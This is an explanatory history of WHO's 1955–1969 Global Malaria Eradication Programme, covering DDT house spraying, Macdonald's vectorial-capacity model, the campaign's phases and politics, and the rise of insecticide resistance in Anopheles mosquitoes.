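# The Global Malaria Eradication Programme, 1955–1969: why it failed and what the failure teaches

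## What was the programme, and how was spraying houses meant to end malaria?

The Global Malaria Eradication Programme was an international campaign to end malaria, coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO) from 1955 to 1969. Its main method was spraying the inside walls of houses with DDT, an insecticide that keeps killing mosquitoes for months. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, voted for the programme in 1955. By the end of 1957, 76 countries and territories were carrying out or planning eradication programmes, according to the United Nations yearbook chapter *The World Health Organization (WHO)*. In 1969 the Assembly accepted that some countries could not reach the goal in the near term. *A historical review of WHO certification of malaria elimination* reports that by then malaria had disappeared from most of Europe, North America and the Caribbean,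 and from parts of Asia and South and Central America. Elsewhere it had fallen steeply, though it had come back in some places, and Africa south of the Sahara had seen little change.

### How malaria passes between people and mosquitoes

Single-celled parasites of the genus *Plasmodium* cause malaria, and female *Anopheles* mosquitoes carry them from person to person. When an infective mosquito feeds, it injects parasites into the skin. They travel to the liver and multiply there for at least five days, then enter the bloodstream and invade red blood cells, where they multiply again and cause fever. Some of the blood parasites later turn into sexual forms, called gametocytes, which can infect the next mosquito that bites.

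*Measuring Malaria for Elimination* (Smith, Smith and Hay, 2009) gives the timings of the parasite's life cycle. Parasites appear in the blood about 11 days after infection, and a person with the most dangerous species becomes infectious to mosquitoes 8 to 10 days after that. Inside the mosquito, the parasite needs another 10 to 16 days to reach the salivary glands. The mosquito feeds several more times during this period, and most infected mosquitoes die before the parasite is ready. An untreated infection in a person lasts far longer, about 200 days on average and sometimes more than a year. Spraying attacked the parasite during its ten or so days in the mosquito, when it was most vulnerable, but had to continue for a period determined by how long infections lasted in people.

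Two species of malaria parasite matter most here. *Plasmodium falciparum*, the dominant species in Africa, causes most of the severe illness and death. *Plasmodium vivax* is common in much of the malarious world outside Africa. Unlike falciparum, some of its parasites lie dormant in the liver. They usually become active after three weeks to a year, and in rare cases later, according to the WHO glossary (2025). Each relapse puts parasites back in the blood without a new bite. One bite can therefore cause several illnesses months apart, and the person can infect mosquitoes during each of them.

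Spraying walls cannot reach parasites lying dormant in the liver. The drug primaquine kills these dormant forms, but the course took fourteen days and followed a course of chloroquine, the standard treatment of the time. WHO's *Malaria Eradication Programmes in the Eastern Mediterranean Region* (1960) records that many countries had not adopted primaquine by 1960 because they lacked medical supervision and hospital places.

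People who catch malaria repeatedly acquire partial immunity. Where transmission is steady, the share of people found to have parasites in their blood rises until late childhood, starts to fall at around age ten, and by age twenty is about a third below its peak. Some of that fall is only apparent, because some infected older people have too few parasites for a microscopist to find. An adult with this immunity may feel well and still pass the parasite on, so finding the last infections requires testing people who are not ill.

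Immunity also fades once exposure stops. Each new infection then becomes more likely to make its carrier ill (malERA Consultative Group on Modeling, 2011, *A Research Agenda for Malaria Eradication*). A campaign that protected people for some years and then lapsed could leave them more vulnerable to a severe epidemic than before.

### Control, elimination and eradication

Malaria specialists now distinguish between control, elimination and eradication. WHO's glossary defines control as reducing the disease to a locally acceptable level through measures that have to continue. Elimination means stopping local transmission of a parasite species in a defined area, and it also requires continuing measures to keep the parasite from re-establishing itself. Eradication means permanently reducing infection to zero worldwide, after which no further measures are needed. A large part of its appeal is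 that only eradication allows spending to end.

In the 1950s officials used the words more loosely, and spoke of "eradication" in a single country or even a province, where the modern word would be elimination. A country that documents of the time describe as having completed "eradication" could therefore still have plenty of *Anopheles* mosquitoes that could pick up the parasite from the next infected traveller.

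Li and colleagues report a later judgement that the programme was really a series of elimination programmes, since its plan never included Africa. That seems right as a description of what happened, but it fits the stated intention less well, because the Assembly adopted worldwide eradication as the goal.

### What DDT changed

Before DDT, campaigns against malaria drained marshes, poured oil on standing water to smother mosquito larvae, and gave out nets and drugs. In the 1930s some also began killing adult mosquitoes indoors with pyrethrum, an insecticide extracted from flowers. Pyrethrum worked but wore off so fast that teams had to spray every week (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, 2011). Few countries could do that at every farmhouse. DDT, which the US Army first used against malaria during the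 Second World War, had to be sprayed only once or twice a year.

House spraying made it possible to protect whole rural populations. Egypt and Iran each sprayed once a year at 2 grams of DDT per square metre of wall, according to WHO's *Report on the Advisory Meeting on Malaria Eradication in Egypt, Iran, Iraq* (1956). In 1955 Iranian teams sprayed 16,106 villages and directly protected about 3.9 million people. Iran was then preparing a five-year eradication plan to cover 40,000 villages.

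Many *Anopheles* species bite indoors at night, then settle on a nearby wall to digest the blood. If the wall has been sprayed with DDT, the mosquito absorbs it through its feet and dies. By then it has often already bitten the person asleep in the room, so spraying mainly protects the people it would have bitten a fortnight later, once the parasite inside it had matured.

The mosquito also runs this risk repeatedly, because it feeds several times while the parasite develops and can land on a sprayed wall after each meal. If each visit killed half the mosquitoes, only one in sixteen would survive four visits. Spraying can therefore stop nearly all mosquitoes from living long enough to transmit malaria, even if many survive any one night.

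Trials in the late 1940s and early 1950s supported this. Nájera and colleagues note that national programmes using DDT showed that spraying could interrupt transmission and that malaria did not necessarily return when spraying stopped. The second finding mattered more for eradication, because a method that worked only while teams kept spraying could have controlled malaria well but not eradicated it.

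### Macdonald's arithmetic

The theory came from George Macdonald, a British malariologist who published two mathematical papers on malaria transmission in 1952. The part of his analysis that concerns mosquitoes later acquired the name vectorial capacity. It is the number of future infective bites that mosquitoes can generate from one infectious person in one day. The formula is:

C = m a² pⁿ / (−ln p)

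- *C* is vectorial capacity.
- *m* is the number of female mosquitoes of the transmitting species per person.
- *a* is the number of times a day that one mosquito bites a human being.
- *p* is the probability that a mosquito survives from one day to the next.
- *n* is the number of days the parasite needs to develop inside the mosquito.
- *ln* is the natural logarithm. The quantity −ln p is the mosquito's daily death rate, and 1/(−ln p) is its average remaining life in days.

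In the formula, an infectious person receives *ma* bites a day. Of the mosquitoes that bite, a fraction *pⁿ* survive the *n* days until the parasite matures. Each survivor then lives another 1/(−ln p) days on average and bites *a* people a day. Multiplying these together gives C. The biting rate is squared because a mosquito has to bite people twice to transmit malaria, once to pick up the parasite and once to pass it on. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that every mosquito that bites the infectious person becomes infected.

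Suppose the parasite needs ten days (n = 10) and spraying cuts daily survival from 0.9 to 0.7 while *m* and *a* stay the same.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.7 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of mosquitoes that live ten days (pⁿ) | 0.349 | 0.028 | 12.3-fold |
| Average days of life after that (1/(−ln p)) | 9.5 | 2.8 | 3.4-fold |
| The two multiplied | 3.31 | 0.079 | about 42-fold |

A seemingly modest change in daily survival lowers vectorial capacity about 42-fold. Halving the number of mosquitoes, say by draining half of the marshes, only halves it. To match the effect of spraying, a campaign against larvae would have to remove nearly 98% of mosquitoes. Spraying's advantage grows when the parasite develops more slowly, as it does in cooler weather. With n = 16, the same change in survival lowers vectorial capacity nearly 190-fold.

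Macdonald understated his case. *Vectorial Capacity*, an online guide to the mathematics from the University of Washington, shows that he overlooked how killing adult mosquitoes also leaves fewer of them to bite people. If new adults keep emerging from the water at the same rate, cutting *p* from 0.9 to 0.7 also reduces *m* about 3.4-fold, and C falls roughly 140-fold in total. This accounts for what Smith and colleagues call the triple effect of DDT. Fewer mosquitoes live long enough to pick up the parasite, fewer of the infected ones live until it matures, and those that do have less time left to bite.

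Whether a fall of this size ends malaria depends on the starting reproduction number, the average number of new cases that one case causes. This number equals C multiplied by the number of days a person stays infectious, with a discount for bites that fail to pass the parasite on. Transmission dies out when the number stays below one, so a 42-fold reduction is enough only where it starts below 42. *A sticky situation* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) sets the practical target at below 0.5, because malaria has to disappear within a reasonable time and people lose immunity along the way. Meeting that target requires a starting number below about 21. By this arithmetic, spraying would fall short wherever transmission was intense enough.

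### What had to be true for spraying to work

The calculation assumes that malaria-carrying mosquitoes rest on sprayed walls, that the insecticide there kills them, and that teams reach nearly every house. Each assumption could fail. Some *Anopheles* species prefer to rest outdoors. Householders wash or replaster their walls, soot from cooking fires covers the insecticide, and mosquitoes can evolve resistance to it. Spraying teams can miss remote hamlets or huts built after their visit.

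Spraying loses much of its effect if it misses even a small share of the mosquitoes. Suppose a tenth of them rest outdoors and live as long as before, while spraying cuts the daily survival probability of the other nine-tenths to p = 0.7. Vectorial capacity then falls about eightfold instead of 42-fold, and the untouched tenth accounts for more than four-fifths of what remains. The result is much the same if the untouched tenth lives in villages the teams missed. This is the main technical reason the planners insisted on what they called total coverage.

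The simple version of the model also treats everyone as equally exposed to bites. In reality, exposure varies widely with how close a house is to the water where mosquitoes breed, how it is built, and who lives in it. Smith and colleagues cite a proposal that 20% of people receive 80% of the bites. Uneven biting makes malaria harder to eliminate than its average prevalence would suggest, because transmission can be intense in some households even when the average is modest.

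Even so, hardly any specialist disputes Macdonald's central point that malaria transmission is extremely sensitive to how long adult mosquitoes live. His formula explains very well why spraying did so much more than draining marshes. It is less useful for predicting whether spraying would be enough in a given district, because that depended on local quantities that nobody had measured in most places.

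### The plan in four phases

WHO's Expert Committee on Malaria, a panel of outside specialists, met in 1956 to design the campaign and described it in its sixth report. The report defined eradication as ending the transmission of malaria and eliminating the reservoir of infective cases, in a campaign limited in time. Teams had to carry out the campaign "to such a degree of perfection" that transmission would not resume when it ended. A mediocre control programme still saved lives, but an eradication campaign that stopped spraying while some transmission remained had failed by the Committee's definition.

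The programme demanded perfection because spraying had a time limit. Once it stopped, the mosquitoes would return in full strength, and any remaining parasites could spread through a population in which many people had no immunity. WHO's regional office for the Eastern Mediterranean wrote in 1960 that the philosophy of malaria eradication did not accept the word "failure". But it also reported that spraying was seasonal, so programmes lost large numbers of experienced spraymen every year, and that in many areas the technique of their hastily trained replacements was not up to standard.

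The plan divided the work in each country into preparation, attack, consolidation and maintenance.

**Preparation.** Staff surveyed and mapped the malarious area and numbered every house and hut, even in the smallest hamlets, so that supervisors could tell which ones the spray teams had missed. They also recruited and trained workers, set up field stations and arranged transport. This phase had no fixed length in principle and ended when the maps, staff, stations and reporting system were in place.

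In the **attack** phase, teams then sprayed every house in the area once or twice a year, aiming to stop transmission completely. Planners expected this to take about three years. Smith and colleagues, in their 2009 chapter, trace that figure to a simple model. If no new infections occur and existing ones clear after about 200 days, the share of people with parasites in their blood falls by about 80% a year, reaching 1% of its starting level within three years.

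The 200-day figure came partly from records of syphilis patients. Before antibiotics, doctors treated syphilis of the brain by deliberately giving patients malaria to induce a fever, and they recorded how long the infections lasted. A short attack was also appealing because it gave mosquitoes less time to evolve resistance.

In hindsight, the three-year figure has clear limits. A fall to one per cent of the starting level would still leave about 3,000 carriers in a district of a million people where 30% carried parasites at the outset. Where transmission had been intense, many people carried several overlapping infections, which took longer to clear than a single one. The model also left out vivax relapses.

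National timetables varied from the plan. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, supplied much of the equipment, and one of its regional directors told its board that a campaign would take four or five years, followed by three years of consolidation. Governments in the Eastern Mediterranean budgeted for five-year programmes. Tunisia, which was short of money and hosting refugees from the war in Algeria, planned for fifteen years.

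In the consolidation phase, surveillance replaced spraying. Agents went from house to house looking for people with fever and took blood samples, which microscopists examined for parasites. In the Eastern Mediterranean, each agent had a share of the population to cover every month. When a test found the parasite, staff were supposed to treat the patient and trace the source of the infection.

At a meeting in Athens in June 1956, delegates from six countries, with members of the Expert Committee present, agreed that surveillance should start while spraying was still going on. By 1960 the regional office was recommending that it start at least two years before spraying ended, because new systems took time to become efficient. The office estimated that a microscopist needed three months of training and three more of supervised work to produce reliable results.

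Some countries started surveillance early. Iran stopped spraying and set up surveillance in 300 villages in 1954, and in 1,200 the following year. In Aleppo, Syria, 137 volunteers took blood samples from suspected cases among a population of 303,000. The regional office thought other countries could copy this to supplement the agents' rounds.

The sixth report also set the criteria for declaring malaria eradicated from an area. An adequate surveillance system had to find no evidence of transmission in three consecutive years of careful searching, with no general spraying or other organised mosquito control in the last two. Li and colleagues attribute the choice of three years to vivax malaria, which the Committee expected to relapse for up to two and a half or three years after transmission had ended. The two years without spraying tested whether a reservoir of infected people remained, because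 the mosquitoes could then return and would presumably spread malaria again if one did. The Committee did not define "adequate" or "careful", which made the rule hard to apply, and its later reports added numerical thresholds.

Macdonald's model informed the design of the attack phase but not of the phases that followed, according to *A Research Agenda for Malaria Eradication*. The planners therefore had a worked-out theory of how to reduce malaria, but they relied mostly on practical judgement to find the last few thousand carriers.

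**Maintenance.** Once an area met the criteria, the special eradication service handed responsibility to the ordinary health services, which had to watch for infected arrivals and stop them from starting new chains of transmission. This phase was to last until malaria had gone from the whole world, so how long any country had to stay on guard depended on how quickly the others finished. Smith and colleagues (2013) note that the programme gave little priority to planning for imported malaria, because most countries could assume that their neighbours would soon be eliminating it too.

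## Why did governments vote for eradication in 1955?

Specialists had argued for decades over whether to fight malaria in short, concentrated campaigns or through slow local improvement. Ronald Ross, the British doctor who discovered in 1897 that mosquitoes transmit the malaria parasite, favoured large campaigns. So did William Gorgas, the US Army doctor who fought yellow fever and malaria during the building of the Panama Canal. Italian and Dutch malariologists and the League of Nations' Malaria Commission disagreed. They wanted each district to build up medical treatment and sanitation, and accepted that this would take a long time.

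The League of Nations' Malaria Commission toured malarious countries in the 1920s and formed a low opinion of antimalarial campaigns. In *Principles and Methods of Antimalarial Measures in Europe* (1927), it described their history as "chiefly a record of exaggerated expectations followed sooner or later by disappointment". Its members had seen places where doctors spent so much time on mosquito larvae that they treated few or none of the sick. They also recalled that after Ross's discovery almost everyone had expected one simple method to work in every malarious district, but nobody had found such a method in nearly thirty years.

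The Commission advised European governments to reduce malaria until it caused little sickness or death, and to attempt "eradication" only in very exceptional circumstances. One of its examples was the English town of Queenborough. Malaria had become a minor disease in England without anyone reducing the mosquitoes, but when infected people arrived in Queenborough from abroad in 1917, a sharp epidemic broke out among the residents. But the Commission's advice was meant for countries that had to weigh malaria against other health needs, and it reflected what specialists knew in 1927. Supporters of DDT could fairly answer that specialists had learned more since then.

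The best-known early campaign, at the Panama Canal works, achieved less than its reputation suggests. Nájera and colleagues credit it with interrupting malaria transmission, but *The World Health Organization's changing goals and expectations concerning malaria, 1948-2019* (Litsios, 2020) describes a steady fall over ten years during which malaria never disappeared. The League's Commission cited the Canal Zone as a place where only continuous work kept malaria down. In 1939 the American malariologist Mark Boyd summed up the prevailing view: "malaria control should not be a campaign, it should be a policy".

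Paul Russell, the leading voice for eradication at the 1955 World Health Assembly, had recommended a more modest approach in the 1930s. He was then working in the Philippines as a malariologist for the Rockefeller Foundation, the American philanthropy that ran much of the period's international health work. He concluded that methods used in the American South cost too much for the rural tropics, and he recommended cheap measures that governments could keep up for decades. DDT changed his mind, and in a book published in 1955 he announced a "DDT era of malariology" and predicted a swift global victory over malaria.

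### The successes that persuaded people

Fred Soper, who also worked for the Rockefeller Foundation, had come to believe in eradication before anyone knew that DDT killed insects. In the 1930s he led a campaign in Brazil that eliminated *Anopheles gambiae*, a highly efficient malaria carrier that had reached the country from Africa. He did it through discipline, timing every task his staff performed and checking the inspectors' movements against their schedules. When an ammunition dump near Rio de Janeiro exploded, he saw from the schedule that one of his inspectors should have been inside, and he sent the man's wife condolences and a death benefit. The man reported for work the next day, and Soper fired him for not having been at the dump as scheduled.

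Soper's work in Brazil against yellow fever and the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* convinced him that nearly any insect-borne disease could be eradicated. But *gambiae* had only recently arrived in Brazil, and the country's native *Anopheles* mosquitoes remained and continued to spread malaria. He had shown that a strict organisation could expel an invading species, but not that it could end an established disease.

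The DDT campaigns were closer to what the Assembly would vote on. *La salud internacional y la Guerra Fría* (Cueto, 2013) reports that the US federal government had stopped paying for DDT spraying by 1953 because malaria had practically gone. Greece and Italy also sprayed with great success, and WHO's malaria staff held up Greece's subsequent active search for remaining cases as a model. WHO's regional office for the Eastern Mediterranean reported that smaller spraying demonstrations had worked in certain Egyptian oases and in groups of villages in Iran, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria, and that these results led the region's delegations to fully support the 1955 resolution.

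These places were a poor sample of the malarious world. The United States, Greece and Italy have winters that interrupt transmission, so spraying had to overcome a lower reproduction number there than in much of the tropics. They also had roads, doctors and experienced malaria services. An oasis is surrounded by desert, which keeps out mosquitoes from unsprayed villages. The League of Nations Commission had noticed that malaria was already receding in parts of Europe in the 1920s without any attack on mosquitoes, so DDT may have received credit for some decline that would have happened anyway.

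Venezuela's DDT campaign also did very well, even though the country is tropical, which makes it hard to blame climate alone for failures elsewhere. The campaign was the strongest tropical evidence for DDT, but its leader, Arnoldo Gabaldón, drew a different conclusion from it than Soper did. Gabaldón did not expect to stop using DDT. According to Litsios, he did not aim for total eradication throughout the country and treated spraying as something to repeat every season, like a vaccination round.

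*'Dodgy dossier' partly to blame for failure of war against malaria*, a news item from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, blames the later failure on faulty intelligence, saying that planners took methods proven in the United States, Greece and Italy to the tropics despite evidence that they would not work there. The item is right about the extrapolation, but "dossier" wrongly suggests that someone hid the weakness, which delegates raised openly in Mexico City.

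### How the proposal reached Mexico City

By 1955 Soper was director of the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, which served as WHO's regional office for the Americas. The region's governments had already adopted one resolution on eradicating malaria there and another on funding the work (PAHO, *Resolutions of the 14th Pan American Sanitary Conference (CSP14)*). The US State Department was providing substantial funds.

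WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, was a Brazilian malariologist and a close friend of Soper's. Soper had hired him for the *gambiae* campaign, helped him to study at Johns Hopkins and, by some accounts, played a vital part in his election in 1953. Litsios cites, only as a possible explanation, the historian John Farley's view that malariologists pushed out Candau's predecessor, Brock Chisholm, by promising eradication. There was certainly friction. Russell complained in his diary about Chisholm's overheard remark that one cultural anthropologist was worth a hundred malaria teams.

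Soper also took the plan to UNICEF, whose Executive Board met two months before the Assembly and endorsed more aid for eradication, with conditions. UNICEF's *Report of the Executive Board (7-18 March 1955)* also shows that Mexico, the Assembly's host, had much at stake. Of the 30 million people in the Americas whom no programme yet protected against malaria, 19 million lived in Mexico, and its government wanted to begin a four-year eradication campaign in 1956.

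When the Assembly met, Russell told the delegates that a campaign for worldwide eradication was already under way, whatever WHO decided. He was alluding to Soper's commitments in the Americas. This was clever, because it let delegates see the choice as whether to join a campaign rather than whether to start one. But he was exaggerating, since only one region had committed itself, and it was not the one where malaria was hardest to eradicate.

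### The case for eradication

The most urgent argument concerned resistance, the ability of some mosquitoes to survive an insecticide and pass that ability on. Researchers had found malaria mosquitoes resistant to DDT in Greece in 1951. Candau reasoned that resistance takes several years to appear, and that prolonged, inconsistent spraying encourages it. He concluded that governments should spray everywhere, thoroughly and at once, so that they could stop before resistance appeared. Once the parasite was gone, resistance to DDT would matter little.

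In 1954, the chief of WHO's malaria section had set out the alternatives in a statement that UNICEF's Board quoted at length. He admitted that the new plan would need more money, more trained staff and better surveillance than existing programmes. If governments declined it, he said, they would at best have to spray year after year, and at worst mosquitoes would become resistant to several insecticides and the whole effort might fail.

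The financial argument for eradication was that a few years of high spending would make later costs much lower. Health ministries already struggled to get money for spraying once malaria no longer caused much sickness. The argument was reasonable, but ministries would face the same difficulty in the consolidation phase, when malaria would be even rarer.

UNICEF's staff estimated that its share would be roughly $5 million a year. International aid for a malaria campaign came to about 12 cents a year for each person protected, and UNICEF expected to help protect at most 40 million people in any one year. If contributions to UNICEF did not rise, it would have to cut its other long-range programmes by about 23% to pay for this. The estimate did not include what governments would have to spend.

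Advocates also presented malaria as a cause of poverty. Soper told UNICEF's Board that the disease often cut workers' output by a third to a half or more, and that no infected region could hope to compete economically with a healthy one. He repeated a saying that "where malaria fails to kill, it enslaves". Russell added, for richer countries, that malaria raised the price of the goods they imported.

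Supporters of eradication argued that malaria kept people poor and that poverty made them more open to communism. Russell warned that malaria could "predispose a community to infection with political germs". Cueto shows that such language was common among American politicians and health officials, who described both malaria and communism as forms of slavery from which poor countries needed to be freed. In 1956 several US agencies agreed on criteria for choosing health programmes abroad, including that a programme should serve American political objectives. Officials also hoped that healthier people would earn more and buy American goods.

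According to Cueto, the Soviet Union and several other communist countries withdrew from WHO between 1949 and 1953, accusing it of serving American imperialism. When they came back, a State Department official told Congress that American support for WHO mattered more than ever.

The Cold War largely explains why the United States was willing to pay. It explains less about why so many other countries voted in favour, since a government with malaria and a successful DDT trial had little need of a geopolitical motive. Litsios suggests that pressure to act against communism, combined with reluctance to attempt social reform, favoured a technical remedy that malariologists could apply on their own. In 1950 Cora Du Bois, an American anthropologist working for WHO, proposed that its malaria teams in India link their work to a broader development experiment. Litsios found no sign that WHO's regional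 director in New Delhi answered any of her letters.

### What the critics said

One of the main objections to eradication was that nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa, which Nájera and colleagues write was obvious from the start. The agencies conceded this within months. UNICEF's *Report of the Executive Board (8-15 September 1955)* explains that UNICEF would support only control in Africa south of the Sahara, because the eradication technique was still unproven there, in the hope of working out a method. WHO's publicity was less careful. A photograph caption from a few years later describes Africa as a major battleground in the world war against malaria.

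Critics also doubted that eradication was feasible across vast areas with poor communications and no public health system. The planners proposed a separate national malaria service, with its own authority and staff, that would last about ten years. WHO assured UNICEF that most local workers would need only brief training. The plan met the objection for spraying, but did not settle who would watch for malaria after the service ended.

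Nobody could say what the whole programme would cost. UNICEF's Board was uneasy about this and about the technical plans, and in March it asked for firmer assurances from a joint committee with WHO. The Board also recognised that once it had helped start a full campaign, it would have a heavy moral responsibility to keep helping until the campaign succeeded. The joint committee met on 6 May 1955, but the Board did not approve the committee's report until September, after the Assembly had voted.

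The remaining objection concerned immunity. D. Bagster Wilson, a British malariologist with long experience in Africa, had argued in 1938 against protecting infants in the most malarious areas, because those who survived repeated infection acquired a valuable immunity. Litsios points out that this position disregarded the children who died. Bagster Wilson was still warning about lost immunity ten years later, and Russell wrote in his diary that he found this unbelievable. Both men attended a 1950 meeting of WHO's malaria experts in Kampala, which advised African governments to control malaria by modern methods as soon as feasible, however intense the disease was.

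The critics' narrower and much better argument in 1955 was that a campaign might stop after protecting people long enough for their immunity to fade. This meant that a government should be confident of continuing a campaign before starting one, not that it should leave any child infected. But nobody could guarantee that a campaign would continue.

### What the resolution gave WHO, and what it withheld

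The Assembly adopted the proposal as resolution WHA8.30 by an overwhelming majority. A draft from twenty-eight countries would have made WHO the "directing and coordinating authority" for the campaign, but the delegates did not accept that wording. They gave WHO a mandate to provide technical advice and coordinate resources, which left each government in charge of its own campaign.

They also created a Malaria Eradication Special Account to receive public and private contributions, but they did not oblige anyone to contribute, and WHO had no power to command governments. In November 1955 Britain's health minister, Iain Macleod, told the House of Commons that the country would pay its share of WHO's ordinary budget but make no separate contribution to the special account (Hansard, 1955).

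In practice, WHO gained a good deal of influence through the conditions attached to aid. International money went only to countries that adopted both the goal and the methods in the Expert Committee's reports. UNICEF required governments to pass the necessary laws, maintain a national malaria service and pledge funds for the whole campaign, and it treated the agreed plan as an international obligation. Governments could refuse these conditions, but they then had to buy their own DDT.

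### Did resistance justify the hurry?

Candau's argument depended on finishing before resistance spread, and the timetable was tight even on the planners' own figures. UNICEF and WHO expected about four years of spraying in a typical area, but they advised planning a national organisation for ten years because some areas would lag. Countries would also start at different times. The Greek mosquitoes had become resistant within about a decade of the US Army's first use of DDT against malaria. Nobody knew how typical this one case was, but it gave little reason to think a worldwide campaign had time to spare.

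Malaria programmes also did not control how fast mosquitoes developed resistance. Farmers and householders were buying so much DDT that its price rose sharply, and mosquitoes could be exposed to it outside the campaign as well as on bedroom walls. Even if a health ministry sprayed perfectly for four years and then stopped, farmers could go on applying DDT to the fields around the village.

In his 1954 statement, WHO's malaria chief described what might happen if governments declined to attempt eradication, but not what would happen if they attempted it and fell behind schedule. They would then have used DDT more widely than before, perhaps given up their older methods, and ended up with the resistant mosquitoes he feared. Advocates compared successful eradication with endless control, but they should also have considered a failed eradication campaign.

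Waiting would have done harm too. Malaria was killing large numbers of children, no other method could protect rural populations as cheaply as insecticide spraying, and continuing ordinary control would also have bred insecticide resistance. Hurrying was sensible for a country that had good services and could expect to finish in a few years.

The argument was much weaker in tropical Africa, where nobody knew how to end transmission. A rushed campaign there could use up DDT's effectiveness without ending it, so the Greek discovery was a reason to look for other methods before depending on DDT. UNICEF's plan to use control projects in Africa to develop a technique was a modest step in that direction. The global programme as a whole was instead based on the assumption that malariologists already had all the knowledge they needed.

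## How did mosquitoes and parasites become resistant, and how much harm did it do?

Houseflies became resistant to DDT before malaria mosquitoes did. A resistant population appeared at Arnas in northern Sweden in 1946, two years after Swedes began using DDT on flies. Others followed near Rome in 1947 and in New York State in 1948. In *Insecticide-resistance and Darwinism* (1957), a lecture he gave while working for WHO, the zoologist Brown explained that the resistant Italian flies were ordinary houseflies, although biologists had at first named them as a separate subspecies. Several laboratories had by then bred equally resistant strains from normal stock.

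### How spraying selects for resistance

Insects become resistant over generations, as an insecticide kills the most susceptible and the others breed, making the next generation slightly harder to kill on average. Flies that survive a small dose of DDT are no better at surviving a large one later, and laboratories that gave successive generations doses too weak to kill never produced a resistant strain. To produce one, they had to kill some of the flies in each generation. Resistance rose slowly at first and then steeply, reaching its maximum after about twenty generations, which takes houseflies about two years in most climates.

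This process requires that a few insects already carry a suitable gene before spraying begins, because DDT does not create the gene. Fruit flies raised in low concentrations of DDT for fifty generations mutated no faster than usual.

The best early evidence from malaria mosquitoes came from northern Nigeria. In 1954 a project there began spraying houses with dieldrin, another long-lasting insecticide, in a district where, according to Brown, nobody had ever seen a synthetic chemical. By November 1955 *Anopheles gambiae* were surviving on the sprayed walls, and a standard test showed that the population was on average eight times as resistant as normal. Staff airmailed eggs from the village of Ambursa to London, where only about 5% hatched. The entomologist George Davidson raised a colony from them that was 800 times as resistant as normal mosquitoes. The field figure was presumably much lower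 because it was an average for resistant and susceptible insects together.

Davidson then crossed the Ambursa mosquitoes with susceptible ones. The proportions among their offspring showed that a single gene caused the resistance, which was intermediate with one copy and high with two. A team could then return in September 1956 and measure how common the gene was in wild mosquitoes. In the sprayed zone, about 90% had two copies. In one unsprayed area 0.04% had a single copy, and in another as many as 6% did, so the gene had been present before dieldrin was used.

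A gene this rare can become common quickly. Suppose one mosquito in 2,500 carries a single copy, and that under spraying one copy doubles the number of surviving offspring while two copies quadruple it. After five generations about 1.3% of mosquitoes carry the gene, after ten about 31%, and after fifteen about 98%. A team that tested a hundred mosquitoes at the fifth generation would expect to find one carrier and could easily find none. It would probably report that the insecticide was working well. Resistance looked sudden to people in the field partly because its early stages were so hard to detect.

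Weak DDT residues can favour resistance, because they kill ordinary mosquitoes less reliably and make it easier for carriers of the resistance gene to survive. In northern Lebanon, *Anopheles sacharovi* reappeared in the autumn of 1953 on walls that teams had sprayed during the previous eighteen months. *Evidence of the development of resistance to DDT by Anopheles sacharovi* (1954) reports that contact with those walls killed only 60% or 45% of the mosquitoes, depending on the technique, compared with 83% to 100% in similar tests some months earlier. The paper concludes that resistance had probably arisen after only two seasons of regular spraying. It lists soot as a suspected cause, because soot absorbs DDT and leaves less of it on the surface. Smoky kitchens could therefore weaken one round of spraying and also speed up resistance to the next.

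### What changes inside a resistant mosquito

Brown found only one constant difference between resistant and susceptible houseflies. Resistant flies had an enzyme that converted DDT into DDE, a compound that did not kill them, by removing hydrogen chloride. Some susceptible flies could do this too, but so slowly that they died first. Appearance, life cycle and the rate at which DDT entered the body were much the same in both groups.

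Mosquitoes can also become resistant through a change in the part of the nerve that DDT attacks. Nerve cells fire by opening and closing tiny gates called sodium channels, and DDT jams them open. A *kdr* ("knock-down resistance") mutation alters the channel so that DDT affects it much less. An insect can have both defences. *Metabolic and Target-Site Mechanisms Combine to Confer Strong DDT Resistance* (Mitchell, Rigden and colleagues, 2014) describes the combination in *Anopheles gambiae*. *Multiple insecticide resistance mechanisms involving metabolic changes and insensitive target sites* describes both types in the malaria mosquitoes of Sri Lanka.

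In the 1950s, a programme whose mosquitoes resisted either DDT or dieldrin could switch to the other, because resistance to one did not also protect them against the other (cross-resistance). Dieldrin still killed DDT-resistant *Anopheles* at normal rates, and DDT still killed dieldrin-resistant *gambiae*. Dieldrin attacks a different nerve protein from DDT, and the enzyme that breaks down DDT does not break down dieldrin.

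Switching insecticides helped for less time than this suggests, because mosquitoes could accumulate defences. In Iran, *Evolution of insecticide resistance and its mechanisms in Anopheles stephensi* dates resistance to DDT to 1957, twelve years after the country first sprayed it, and resistance to its replacement, dieldrin, to 1959–1960. Iran turned to malathion, from a third chemical family, in 1968. Malathion still killed 99% of test mosquitoes in 1975, but *An. stephensi* was resistant to it by 1976. Mosquitoes did become susceptible to dieldrin again after Iran stopped using it, but this took decades, and the campaign was planned to last only a few years.

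Cross-resistance became a much greater problem later, with the pyrethroids, synthetic relatives of the pyrethrum that teams had sprayed before DDT. Pyrethroids act on the same sodium channel as DDT, so one *kdr* mutation protects mosquitoes against both. *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control* notes that DDT resistance is now appearing even in countries that never used DDT.

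### From Greece to Central America

The first malaria mosquito known to resist DDT was *Anopheles sacharovi* in Greece. Most accounts date this to 1951, but *Resistance of Anopheles sacharovi Favre to DDT* (1973) gives 1949. It took some time to rule out poor spraying and bad batches of insecticide. The same species later proved resistant in Lebanon, and then in Turkey and in south-western Iran in 1959. By 1957 Brown had also listed DDT-resistant *Anopheles* in Java and Saudi Arabia.

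Dieldrin fared worse, with resistance appearing in 1955 both in Nigeria and, in *Anopheles quadrimaculatus*, in Mississippi. *A Case of Dominant Dieldrin Resistance in Anopheles gambiae Giles* (Davidson and Hamon, 1962) describes a village population in the Ivory Coast in which raising the test dose tenfold killed hardly any more mosquitoes, so heavier spraying would have been pointless. The resistance was also dominant, meaning one copy of the gene gave full protection. A dominant gene spreads faster when it is rare, because nearly all its carriers then have just one copy.

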